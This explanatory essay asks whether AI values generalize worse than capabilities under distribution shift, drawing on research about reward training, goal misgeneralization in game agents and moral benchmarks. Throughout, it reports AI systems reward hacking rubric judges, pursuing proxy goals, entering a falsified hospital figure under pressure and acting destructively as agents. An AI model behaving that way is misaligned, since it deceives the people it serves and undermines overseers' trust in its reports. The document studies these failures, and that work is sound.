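# Whether values generalize worse than capabilities under distribution shift

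## What it means for values and capabilities to generalize

An AI system generalizes when what it learned in one range of situations carries over to others. Developers usually ask whether capabilities generalize, such as whether a model that learned to program from public code can also work with a company's private code. The same question applies to values, meaning what a system favours when it has a choice, such as whether it tells a customer the truth when a falsehood would end the conversation sooner. Researchers disagree about whether values generalize less reliably than capabilities, partly over the facts and partly over what "less reliably" means.

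### Training by reward

A company that wants an assistant to answer customers in a chat window might start with a language model, a network that a developer has trained to predict text using a very large body of writing. The model can continue any text, courteous or rude, so the developer trains it further on its own answers. The model produces an answer, a procedure scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scoring procedure is called the reward signal.

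The scores can come from people, who see two answers to the same customer and pick the better one. People are slow and expensive, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer the raters would pick, and let it score the rest. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A related method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the rated pairs. In some fields, an automatic check can replace the raters, such as a unit test that runs the program or a script that compares the result with a known answer. A score from such a check is called a *verifiable reward*, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes mathematics and code as its main uses.

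Customer service offers few such checks. A refund has a correct amount, but no script can confirm that the assistant treated the customer fairly. Developers may instead write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and have another language model judge each criterion. In the version Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, the reward is the total weight of the criteria that an answer meets, divided by the total of the positive weights. Suppose the company's rubric has +5 for the right amount, +3 for explaining the next step and −4 for promising something the company does not offer. An answer with the right amount, no next step and a false promise scores (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125. Such a score is easier to inspect than a bare number from a reward model, but it is still a stand-in for what the company wants. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement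 Learning* (2026) points out that training pushes a model to pass the rubric as the judge applies it, which may differ from what the rubric's writers intended.

### Distribution shift

Now the company gives the assistant access to customer accounts, so it can issue refunds, change addresses and cancel contracts. The customers and their complaints are the same, but the assistant now operates software as well as writing replies, its tasks take many steps, and its mistakes directly affect accounts. A difference like this between the situations a system was trained on and those it encounters later is called a distribution shift. The system can behave differently after the shift even if its network hasn't changed.

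This shift has caused problems in practice. Anthropic attributes misconduct by its Claude 4 model in staged tests largely to the fact that the great majority of the data meant to make the model helpful and harmless was ordinary chat without tool use. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) isolates the effect by counting only requests that a model had refused in chat, and reports that the model does not reliably refuse the matching action once it has tools.

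### Capability and value, defined by behaviour

A capability is what a system can do when its behaviour is directed at doing it. A value is what its behaviour consistently favours when the system could act otherwise, so if an assistant never overcharges anyone because it cannot reach the billing system, that is not evidence about its values. Neither definition involves a claim about inner experience.

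Capabilities and values also differ in how they affect success. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, model success on a task that depends on a capability as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the transition and σ an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. In this model, more ability never makes success less likely. For tendencies such as caution or agreeableness, which they call propensities, they multiply two such curves, σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), and rescale the result. Success is then likely only when the propensity θ lies between l and u. For example, an assistant will turn away honest customers if it is too reluctant to give refunds and pay fraudsters if it is too willing.

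The band also depends on the task. In their example, a system that likes red chooses between a red pot holding $100 and a blue pot holding more. Even a slight liking for red can make it choose the wrong pot when the blue one holds $101, but a fairly strong liking does no harm when the blue one holds $200. So a new situation can narrow the band while the tendency stays the same. This is a reason to measure the two kinds of generalization separately, though it doesn't show which is worse.

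Failures after a shift can be divided the same way. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, distinguish capability misgeneralization, where the system becomes incompetent, from goal misgeneralization, where it competently pursues a goal its developers did not intend. An assistant that makes mistakes with the refund software shows capability misgeneralization, while one that uses the software well but aims to close cases fast, whether or not customers get their money, shows goal misgeneralization.

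### Honesty about uncertainty: a skill, a value or both?

Some traits fit neither definition neatly. Suppose a customer asks when a refund will arrive, and the records do not settle it. A good answer admits the uncertainty, which requires the assistant to estimate how likely it is to be right, a skill researchers call calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. That model is perfectly calibrated, even though three in ten of its answers are wrong. But the assistant must also report its estimate when a confident guess would please the customer more, and whether it does so depends on what its behaviour favours.

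Training can build a capability while working against a value. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, imagine two similar models, one that answers "I don't know" when unsure and one that always guesses. The guessing model scores higher on most tests, because a right answer earns one point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average.

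Experiments can measure the two parts separately. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) first gave models prompts that created an incentive to state something false about a checkable fact. They then asked about the same fact in neutral terms and took consistent answers as the models' beliefs. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the accuracy of the neutral answers and −0.60 with honesty under pressure. Those models date from early 2025 or before, and the researchers attribute differences in honesty partly to developers' choices in later training, so the figures are no guide to current systems. There is still a split among newer models, though in a different form. In the *All evaluations* rankings published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on a test of factual recall, at 68%, while Gemini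 4 Argon has the lowest rate of answering wrongly instead of abstaining.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) examines the internal activity of three families of small open models. In one model, a simple linear readout of this activity tracked how often the model would answer a question correctly, with a correlation of 0.80. The pattern of activity associated with the model's stated confidence was almost unrelated to that readout. The model therefore contained information about its accuracy that its stated confidence did not reflect. This doesn't quite show an unused skill, because the researchers' readout extracted the information.

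Honesty about uncertainty is therefore both a value and a capability, and changing the incentive helps to tell which has failed. Suppose the company tells the assistant that wrong answers now lose points. If its stated confidence then comes to match its accuracy, it already had the skill, but its behaviour had favoured something other than accurate confidence. If its confidence stays wrong under every incentive anyone tries, the skill is probably missing. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly distinguishes dishonesty from incompetence, but cautions that researchers have no working definition of honesty to test when they cannot find out what a model assesses as true.

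### Core and spurious features

A reward signal scores a whole answer, which has many properties. A core feature is a property that makes behaviour better by the standard the trainers intend. A spurious feature is correlated with high reward in training but does not make the behaviour better. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, illustrate the difference with a photograph of a boat, where the boat is the core feature and the blue background is the spurious one. A classifier that relies on blueness does well on boats photographed against water but fails on a boat on a trailer. Models tend to learn the simpler of two useful patterns, and blueness is simpler than the shape of a boat. In customer service, length, politeness and agreement with the customer can be spurious features.

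A model can learn to rely on a spurious feature even when the feature is not simple and the raters make no mistakes. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* for a simplified version of DPO in which the model scores each answer by a weighted sum of its features. To a first approximation, training changes the weights by an amount w that satisfies Σw = (2/β)μ. Here μ is the average feature difference between the preferred and the rejected answer, Σ is the matrix of average products of those differences, and β is a constant that limits how far training moves the model.

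An invented example shows the consequence. Quality is the core feature and length is the spurious one. The better answer wins every comparison, by a quality gap of 0.5 in half of the pairs and 2 in the other half. Independently of that gap, the winner is one unit longer in three-quarters of the pairs and one unit shorter in the rest. Then μ is (1.25, 0.5), the diagonal entries of Σ are 2.125 and 1, and the off-diagonal entry is 0.625. Solving the equation gives length 0.3 times the weight of quality, although the raters never cared about length. This happens because training pushes for a comfortable margin on every pair, and length supplies some of that margin where two answers differ little in quality.

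In accounts work, the better answer may often be the shorter one. An answer that is better by 0.5 but two units shorter now scores 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 relative to its rival, so it ranks lower. Collecting more comparisons of the original kind does not help, because the weight of 0.3 per unit of length depends only on averages that a larger sample leaves unchanged.

### Four meanings of "harder to generalize"

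The most literal meaning of "values generalize worse than capabilities" is that performance on values drops more after the same shift. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post by Moya's group that accompanies the paper, describes training a small Llama model to choose hotels. The model chose correctly 92% of the time on pairs like those in training, but 64% of the time once the experimenters reversed the link between a hotel's merits and irrelevant details such as its street number. This result gives only one drop, and testing the claim requires comparing two, one for a value and one for a capability.

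"Harder" can also mean that a system needs more data for the same robustness. In another of the group's experiments, a neural network's accuracy under reversed correlations stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. Data from the original range may never be enough, however much is added, so any count of the data needed has to include examples from outside that range.

Value failures may also be harder to notice. When the refund software rejects a malformed request, it logs the error. When an assistant keeps quiet about a refund, the transcript still reads pleasantly and the customer is satisfied. Finally, value failures may do more harm. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) observe in *Mind the GAP* that people can filter or ignore a harmful text, while a forbidden action may do irreversible damage as soon as it runs. Clumsy actions can do the same, so severe harm doesn't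 distinguish value failures from capability failures.

Whether a system's values generalize worse than its capabilities can depend on which of these meanings is used. In the invented figures below, the skill is working out the refund a customer is due, and the value is telling the customer about it when silence would close the case sooner.

| | Skill: working out the refund | Value: telling the customer |
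|---|---|---|
| Success in chat | 90% | 98% |
| Success after the move to accounts | 70% | 90% |
| New examples needed to win back the loss | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of failures that routine checks catch | 95% | 30% |
| Average cost of a failure | $15 | $400 |

The skill's success rate fell by 20 percentage points and the value's by 8, so the value generalized better by absolute decline. It generalized worse by proportional increase in failures, which rose fivefold for the value, from 2% to 10%, and threefold for the skill, from 10% to 30%. The value also needs five times as many new examples as the skill. In a thousand cases of each kind, the checks miss 15 of the 300 skill failures and 70 of the 100 value failures. The total costs are $4,500 for the skill and $40,000 for the value. Different numbers could reverse any of these comparisons.

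### The two claims

One side holds that ethics generalizes like any other skill, so a system that keeps its abilities in new situations will keep its good conduct about as well. The other holds that values generalize worse than capabilities, because a system can remain capable after a shift while its behaviour favours something that only correlated with the intended value in training. Both are mainly claims about how much performance drops after a shift and how much data is needed to prevent the drop. How visible and harmful the failures are has more to do with how much the answer matters than with which side is right.

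The equation for spurious weights applies equally to values and capabilities. It would give length the same 0.3 whether the raters were judging fairness or arithmetic. Any difference in how the two generalize must therefore come from the reward signals. A good unit test fails a program that only looks right, while a rater or a rubric judge may well reward an assistant that only looks fair. But tests miss some errors, and developers also use human ratings to teach many capabilities. Whether values generalize worse thus depends largely on whether the reward signals that teach them contain more false proxies than the signals that teach capabilities. A false proxy is a feature that earns almost as much reward as the intended one in training but diverges from it elsewhere.

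## Goal misgeneralization, where ability carries over and the goal does not

An agent that has learned a false proxy can stay competent in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal. Researchers were publicly discussing this possibility by 2016. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) first demonstrated it in trained systems, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained neural networks to play simple video games and then changed one feature of each game. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the game about a coin to explain goal misgeneralization.

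### A coin, a maze and some keys

In CoinRun, the agent (the network that controls the player) starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only points come from the coin, which earns 10. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right end. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, getting to the end and getting to the coin had always earned the same reward.

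The failure became much rarer when the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, and more randomization helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm. Scattering the coin over the last 20% of each training level was enough for their agents to collect coins anywhere in a level. Without that variety, their agent scored almost the same whether or not the coin was visible, so it probably got coins only by bumping into them.

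"Reach the end of the level" only loosely describes what the agent learned. The training method uses an actor, which picks the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates peaked near the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 cases, away from the spot the critic rated highest. Apparently, the actor had learned to go right and the critic had learned to predict high reward at the wall.

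In a maze game, a mouse always found its cheese in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. Varying the cheese's position in training helped less here: the researchers scattered it over increasingly large regions around the corner, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line. The researchers replaced it with a red line and a yellow gem, and the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. That is a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, and training did not establish whether the goal was the line or the color yellow.

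The remaining game rewards opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so gathering every key was a good strategy. In test levels, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of a game trying to reach the key icons in its inventory display.

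Shah and colleagues produced a similar failure in a language model without any reward training. They gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3 after asking for the unknown values. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when given 6 + 2 it responded "What's 6?" It gave the right answer, 8, only after the user replied "6". It could do the sum, and its instructions were to give the answer once all the values were known, but its behaviour fitted a rule of asking at least one question first.

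### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as low reward in a new environment combined with behaviour that looks goal-directed. To make "looks goal-directed" precise, they compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. Either the agent is pursuing some reward function R, or it is a "device", a fixed table of reactions d to whatever it faces. Each explanation gets an average probability over all its versions:

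p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

η is the prior weight given to each goal or device. If reward is low and p_agt exceeds p_dev on average, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization. The researchers tested this on artificial paths across a 20 × 20 grid. For paths that led efficiently to the target's old location, the formula gave a probability of 0.9999 that a goal explained them. For paths that wandered at random after the starting point changed, it gave 0.07. The researchers concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger settings and that choosing the prior weights is hard.

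Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization in terms of capabilities. A model is capable of a task if someone can quickly tune it to do the task well, for instance with a better prompt or a little extra training. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the model is capable of the intended task in the new setting but does some other task well instead. This definition covers any learning system, including Gopher, while the formula above assumes reinforcement learning. It is also stricter, because it requires that the model be capable of the intended task.

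The two definitions can differ on the customer-service assistant that closes cases fast and leaves refunds unpaid. If a clearer instruction is enough to make it pay them, the failure is goal misgeneralization under both definitions. If it cannot operate the refund screen but still closes cases efficiently, Langosco's definition applies, because the assistant's behaviour is still goal-directed and still scores badly. Under Shah's definition, this is a capability failure. Shah's stricter definition is more useful for comparing values with capabilities, since it doesn't attribute a missing skill to the system's values.

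### When a proxy can pass training

These experiments do not establish how rare the revealing situations must be before training stops correcting the proxy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) gives a formal answer. It sorts levels by whether the proxy goal and the intended goal require different behaviour. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. A maze with the cheese in the corner is an example. A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is best for the proxy has a return on the intended goal more than C below the best achievable. Return is total reward, with later rewards discounted, on a scale from 0 to 1.

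A *proxy-distinguishing shift* is an increase in the share of C-distinguishing levels, from α in training to β in deployment. All other levels are non-distinguishing. Training is never perfect, so the formal model allows training to stop at any policy whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the best.

If α ≤ ε, some policy passes training, pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, and falls more than β × C short of the best return there (Theorem 1). The proof uses a policy that does whatever is best for the proxy in every level, chosen to fall more than C short of the best return in the distinguishing levels. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in distinguishing levels, because returns run from 0 to 1. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is within the tolerance. In deployment it loses more than C in a share β of the levels.

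Suppose 0.5% of training levels distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, and training stops once the average return is within 0.01 of the best. A policy that pursues the proxy loses at most 0.005 on average, so it meets this criterion. If 90% of deployment levels distinguish the two goals and the policy loses more than 0.8 of the return in each, its average loss in deployment is more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

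By the same arithmetic, if this policy loses more than 0.8 in every distinguishing level, training would rule it out once those levels made up 1.25% of the total, because its training loss would then exceed 0.01. A proxy that loses only 0.1 per level could remain until they made up 10%. Mildly harmful proxies are therefore harder to remove than disastrous ones, at least where the reward signal scores the distinguishing levels correctly. The theory assumes that it does, which is a large assumption for a value such as fairness to customers.

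Even perfect training would not help if no training level distinguished the intended goal from another. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related result about two goals that have the same best policies throughout training but diverge sharply elsewhere. It shows that training on the intended goal can yield an agent that is competent in every environment but pursues the other goal in some of them.

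Both results show what training could produce, but neither models a network's inductive bias (its tendency to learn some rules before others), so neither gives the probability that training will find the bad policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues investigated this experimentally in three small grid games. Under ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels, rather than the regret-based training they propose, agents kept pursuing the proxy until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the mix in two games and about 1% in the third. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every environment.

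### Telling a failure of goal from a failure of ability

The yellow gem was a mixed case. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that the software shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent sees it. This made the line vanish about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. When an agent heads for the gem because the line is missing from its image, quick tuning would not make the line visible, so that part of the result was a capability failure by Shah's definition.

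They then rebuilt the game so that the objects always showed up, trained more than 1,000 agents, and measured preference and competence separately. They measured competence as the average number of steps an agent took to reach an object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. Most of the first 100 agents stayed competent and strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so bad images alone did not explain the failure. But when a green line replaced the red one, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem. These agents differed only in the random seed, which set their initial weights and their training levels.

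Ramanauskas and Şimşek favour the explanation that an agent receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. An agent could use either channel to find the yellow line, and which one it used was arbitrary. Agents that relied on red went for the gem, while those that relied on green went for the green line. An observer had concluded from one test that the agent preferred yellow, but a second test contradicted this. Any proxy goal inferred from a system's behaviour in a single new situation could be wrong in the same way.

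Some failures belong to neither category, because the reward signal favoured the wrong behaviour. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant that gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps its training contained few harmful questions, so "be informative" fitted the feedback as well as "be informative unless it does harm". But the people rating its answers were told to put helpfulness first during training, and may have preferred answers like this one, in which case the model learned what they rewarded.

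In principle, researchers can distinguish goal misgeneralization from a faulty reward by scoring the new behaviour with the original reward. The CoinRun agent scores badly, while a system that exploits a faulty reward scores well. This test is easy when the reward is for reaching a coin, but when it comes from human ratings, researchers must know what the raters would have preferred in a case they may never have seen. This is one reason value failures are hard to diagnose.

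### Is it only shortcut learning?

The classifier that detects blue water instead of boats fails in much the same way. Shah and colleagues count a similar case, a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, as goal misgeneralization with "detect snow" as the goal. If they are right, the term covers much of what machine-learning researchers already called shortcut learning, or reliance on spurious features. Either way, both problems arise because more than one rule fits the training data.

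Abdel Sadek and colleagues distinguish agents that learn a shortcut reward function from agents that learn a shortcut policy. An agent with a shortcut policy has learned a reaction that happened to work, such as turning left at every junction, and it fails in a new maze. An agent with a shortcut reward function finds new routes to the same wrong place, as the mouse did when it reached the corner of mazes it had never seen. A classifier gives a single answer and has no route to adapt, so calling its error a wrong goal adds little. The term is more useful for systems that act over many steps.

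*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence that such agents have something like goals. Brown and Young trained 108 maze agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape, most of them on one object and then on another. They then offered each agent all 276 pairings of 24 objects, including a colour and two shapes that had never appeared in training. Using three-quarters of the pairs, they fitted a model that gives each object a single score. For 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the model correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. If the agents had merely broken down outside training, their choices should have formed no pattern.

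Shape usually mattered more than colour in these mazes, the reverse of the yellow-gem result, so there is no general rule about which feature a network will follow. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even for features that the second target lacked. An agent's proxy depends on its whole training history, and the final stage may not erase the effects of earlier ones.

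### Why more competence can make the result worse

Ngo and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that plans using two learned models, one that predicts the outcome of each action and one that predicts that outcome's reward. Better outcome predictions usually reduce capability failures. But if the reward model has a systematic bias, they make the agent more effective at reaching the wrong outcome. A developer who responds to poor results with additional general training could make them worse.

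Shah and colleagues observed this in a small grid world where an agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. Early in training, the agent chopped so few trees that the forest stayed full, and every improvement in chopping increased its reward. "Chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" therefore earned similar rewards. As the agent got better, it cleared the forest and then earned almost nothing for a long period. Because training never stopped, the agent eventually learned to chop sustainably. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out and the agent had no chance to recover.

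Another of their examples shows both kinds of failure in one agent. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which did little harm. When they replaced the partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it from penalty to penalty and scored far worse than it would have by moving at random, even though its observations included the penalties.

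Competence adds to the damage when pursuing the proxy destroys something the intended goal needs, such as the last trees. It does not always make the outcome worse, since an agent that runs past the coin and one that falls into a pit on the way both fail to collect it.

### How often goals fail

None of this shows that goals fail more often than capabilities. Shah and colleagues note that they deliberately designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how likely it is. The CoinRun design also favours capability, because the agent trained on 100,000 different layouts but the coin was always in the same position. Langosco and colleagues list varied training as a precondition of goal misgeneralization, because without it the agent memorizes sequences of moves and its skill fails too. A fair comparison would include as much variety for learning the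 goal as for learning the skill. When Langosco and colleagues added a little variety to the coin's position, most of the problem went away.

Some evidence suggests the opposite. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran language models repeatedly on the same questions and split their errors into bias (the same mistake every time) and variance (a different outcome each time). They interpreted bias as consistent pursuit of a wrong goal and variance as incoherence. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of error that came from variance. They also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a procedure that steps towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it steadily.

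This is a useful counterweight, though it doesn't settle the comparison either. Bias is an imperfect sign of a wrong goal, because a model can make the same mistake in every long division just because it lacks skill. The commercial models date from 2025. More importantly, the tasks had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives were not meaningfully misspecified. They worry that where objectives are badly specified, bias would come to dominate as models become more capable.

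## The argument that ethics generalizes like any other skill

The agents in the maze games started with no knowledge, so they had to learn what to pursue from the reward alone. A language model starts value training after learning to predict a vast amount of human writing, including advice columns, court rulings and arguments about who behaved badly. Some researchers conclude that its values should carry over to new situations about as well as any other skill. Their argument has four steps:

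1. Moral judgement is largely knowledge and perception, and models acquire both from human text.
2. Training can connect that knowledge to conduct.
3. The model already has the relevant concepts, so a little data is enough to point to the right one.
4. A model's values therefore carry over as far as its understanding does.

On this view, an assistant that moves from chat to working on customers' accounts will still treat people fairly for the same reason it can still do arithmetic. It has learned what a fair refund is, and it has learned to act on that knowledge.

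### Millidge's five reasons

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, defends a stronger claim, that values generalize better than capabilities, and gives two reasons. The first is that the reward model in RLHF works although developers put little effort into it, and it is often only a small network, or a single linear layer, on top of the main model. The second is that it is easier to tell whether an outcome would be good than to bring it about, just as checking a proof is generally easier than finding one. Steven Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, gives the example that someone with no idea how to make a super-plague can still be firmly against making one.

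Millidge also argues that uncertainty about values is easier to handle. A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and will usually do fine, while a system that is unsure how to reach an outcome has to explore. Millidge's remaining reasons are that few human problems come from mistaking bad situations for good ones and that young children know what they want long before they can get it.

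The point about checking has some experimental support. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports that a reward model trained on the easier problems in a mathematics test can score solutions to the harder ones effectively. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI researcher Jan Leike observes that it is easier for a person to confirm a bug that a model has pointed out than to find it, though people still struggle to evaluate a whole code base. But checking is not always easier. Writing a program takes less work than showing that nobody can break into it, and judging an action by its consequences requires predicting them.

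The other reasons are weaker. Caution helps only when a system is uncertain, and a system that has learned a proxy goal may be confidently wrong. Slaveholders who defended slavery as a good institution were able to free people, so their failure was one of values rather than ability.

All five reasons concern recognizing good outcomes, and Millidge concedes that they leave open how to instil values in a system that acts partly from learned habit. He also grants that a model trained directly against a reward model may find the reward model's blind spots. The philosopher Seth Lazar makes a more recent case in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), which addresses the gap between recognizing what is good and doing it. He distinguishes analytical competence, the ability to recognize and understand moral reasons, from practical competence, the disposition to act on them. He is increasingly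 confident that models can analyse single cases well, and suspects that no fundamental obstacle keeps them from also acting well.

### What models know about morality

Moral knowledge appears early in a model's training. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined 25 stages in the training of OLMo-3, a small open model, and found that a simple linear readout of the model's internal activity detected moral content with 100% accuracy at every stage. The directions representing moral content in that activity had a cosine similarity of 0.87 to their final form after 1,000 steps, and 0.999 by the end of pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict text. Later training rotated them by about 40 degrees but did not rebuild them. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found moral structure in seven models that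 had only had pretraining. Still, a model can detect that a sentence is about morality without making good moral judgments.

Hendrycks and colleagues published ETHICS, a widely cited benchmark of judgement, in 2020. It consists of short scenarios with answers from crowdworkers, and three of its categories correspond to moral theories. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024), Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, who both have professional training in philosophy, relabelled 100 random items from each of these three categories. They disagreed with the official answer on 19% of the utilitarianism items. They also found that 17% of the utilitarianism items and 8% of the deontology items lacked the context needed to answer them correctly. In 18% of the deontology items, knowing what is physically impossible was enough to get the answer right.

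They also argue that the benchmark misrepresents the theories. Its deontology items test whether a model can follow moral rules, but rule utilitarians also follow rules. The difference is that rule utilitarians choose rules by their consequences, and the items do not test the reasons for choosing a rule. A high score on ETHICS is therefore weak evidence of moral understanding.

MoReBench, a newer benchmark, tests reasoning instead of verdicts. Philosophers wrote a rubric for analysing each dilemma, and strong models' analyses earned only about 60% to 75% of the points. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) asked models to write the rubrics themselves. Rubrics by three large commercial models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' content. Zhu and Lazar also concluded that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were too specific by MoReBench's own standard. After language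 models rewrote these criteria, the average score for analyses rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

These results suggest that the original scores understated models' knowledge, but they are less impressive than they look. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered 86% of the philosophers' content, more than the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either listing moral considerations is easy even for weak models, or the language model that judged the matches accepted loose ones. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that rubrics cannot test whether a recommendation follows from the considerations behind it.

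*Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares how well BERT, a small language model from 2018, learns to sort situations by the moral principle at stake and to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Accuracy on new reviews rose steadily with more training data. Accuracy on new moral situations improved slightly on one dataset and not at all on the other, with training sets of up to 210,000 examples.

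The researchers' explanation is that situations with the same moral label can have little else in common. "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed" both fall under authority and subversion. This is hard for a model that relies on similar wording. But many people would also miss those labels, and BERT is a poor guide to current models.

It is also unclear whether models' good answers come from moral reasoning or from patterns in the training text. Haas and colleagues call this the "facsimile problem", according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). The problem matters for generalization because a memorized pattern may not fit an unfamiliar case. Lazar's group tested a mild version of this by asking models for the morally relevant features of 1,000 generated cases, then adding irrelevant detail or surrounding the cases with chat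 transcripts. The models still picked out largely the same features. The claim that models have moral knowledge looks sound, at least for cases described in text.

### From knowledge to conduct

An assistant could know that hiding a refund is wrong and hide it anyway. Reblitz-Richardson's *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) measures how often models do what they know is wrong. In one scenario, a hospital administrator called Dana must report the average emergency-room wait, which is 38 minutes. A figure below 30 would earn the hospital a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's. OLMo-3 consistently chose the honest figure when asked in the third person what Dana should do, but it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs when placed in Dana's role.

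Each scenario has a twin without the pressure, because some of the difference between the model's judgements and actions could come from the change of role, or from the model reasoning before it judged but not before it acted. The main results for OLMo-3 come from scenarios in which its actions were mixed or clearly contradicted its judgement. In 19% of these, the model mostly took the action it had judged wrong, compared with 10% of the twins and 58% when an operator ordered the wrong action. The difference between 19% and 10% is barely distinguishable from chance, but a finer measure, based on the probability the model gave each option, shows a clear, though small, effect of pressure. Across all 586 scenarios, pressure widened the gap between acting and judging by 1.8 percentage points of probability.

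The most useful comparison for the claim that training can connect knowledge to conduct is between two assistants built from the same pretrained Llama model. Meta's version showed a gap of 2.8 points, while Tulu 3, trained by the research institute Ai2, showed no detectable gap. The difference must come from the later training, but the experiment does not show which part. Reasoning about the stakes before acting also moved the two models that had a gap back towards their own judgement.

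These are small models choosing from short lists of options. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the gap between knowing what is right and doing it widens sharply once models work as autonomous agents. In staged tests with conflicting goals or social pressure, models that did well on tests of moral judgement could still act destructively. Training can evidently get models to act on what they know about ethics, but models that do so in a short exercise may not in a long task.

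### Is virtue a skill?

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle compares becoming virtuous to learning a craft. People become builders by building, and they become just by doing just acts. Julia Annas develops the comparison in *Intelligent Virtue* (2011). In her account, a beginner copies a teacher, but someone who has mastered the skill understands why the teacher worked that way and can handle a job the teacher never demonstrated. An honest person likewise sees what honesty requires in a situation nobody has described before. Defenders of the argument expect models to generalize in the same way.

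Aristotle also noticed a limit to the comparison. In Book VI, chapter 5, he remarks that in a craft, a person who errs on purpose is better than one who errs by accident, while in practical wisdom and the virtues, the person who errs on purpose is worse. An expert can therefore err on purpose and remain an expert, but a person who is unjust on purpose is not a just person. Philippa Foot, a critic of the skill model, gives an example in her essay *Virtues and Vices* (1978). A teacher who misspells a word on the blackboard to make a point can say "I did it deliberately" and remain a good speller, but nobody can answer a charge of dishonesty that way. Foot concludes that a virtue is more than a capacity, because it has to engage the will.

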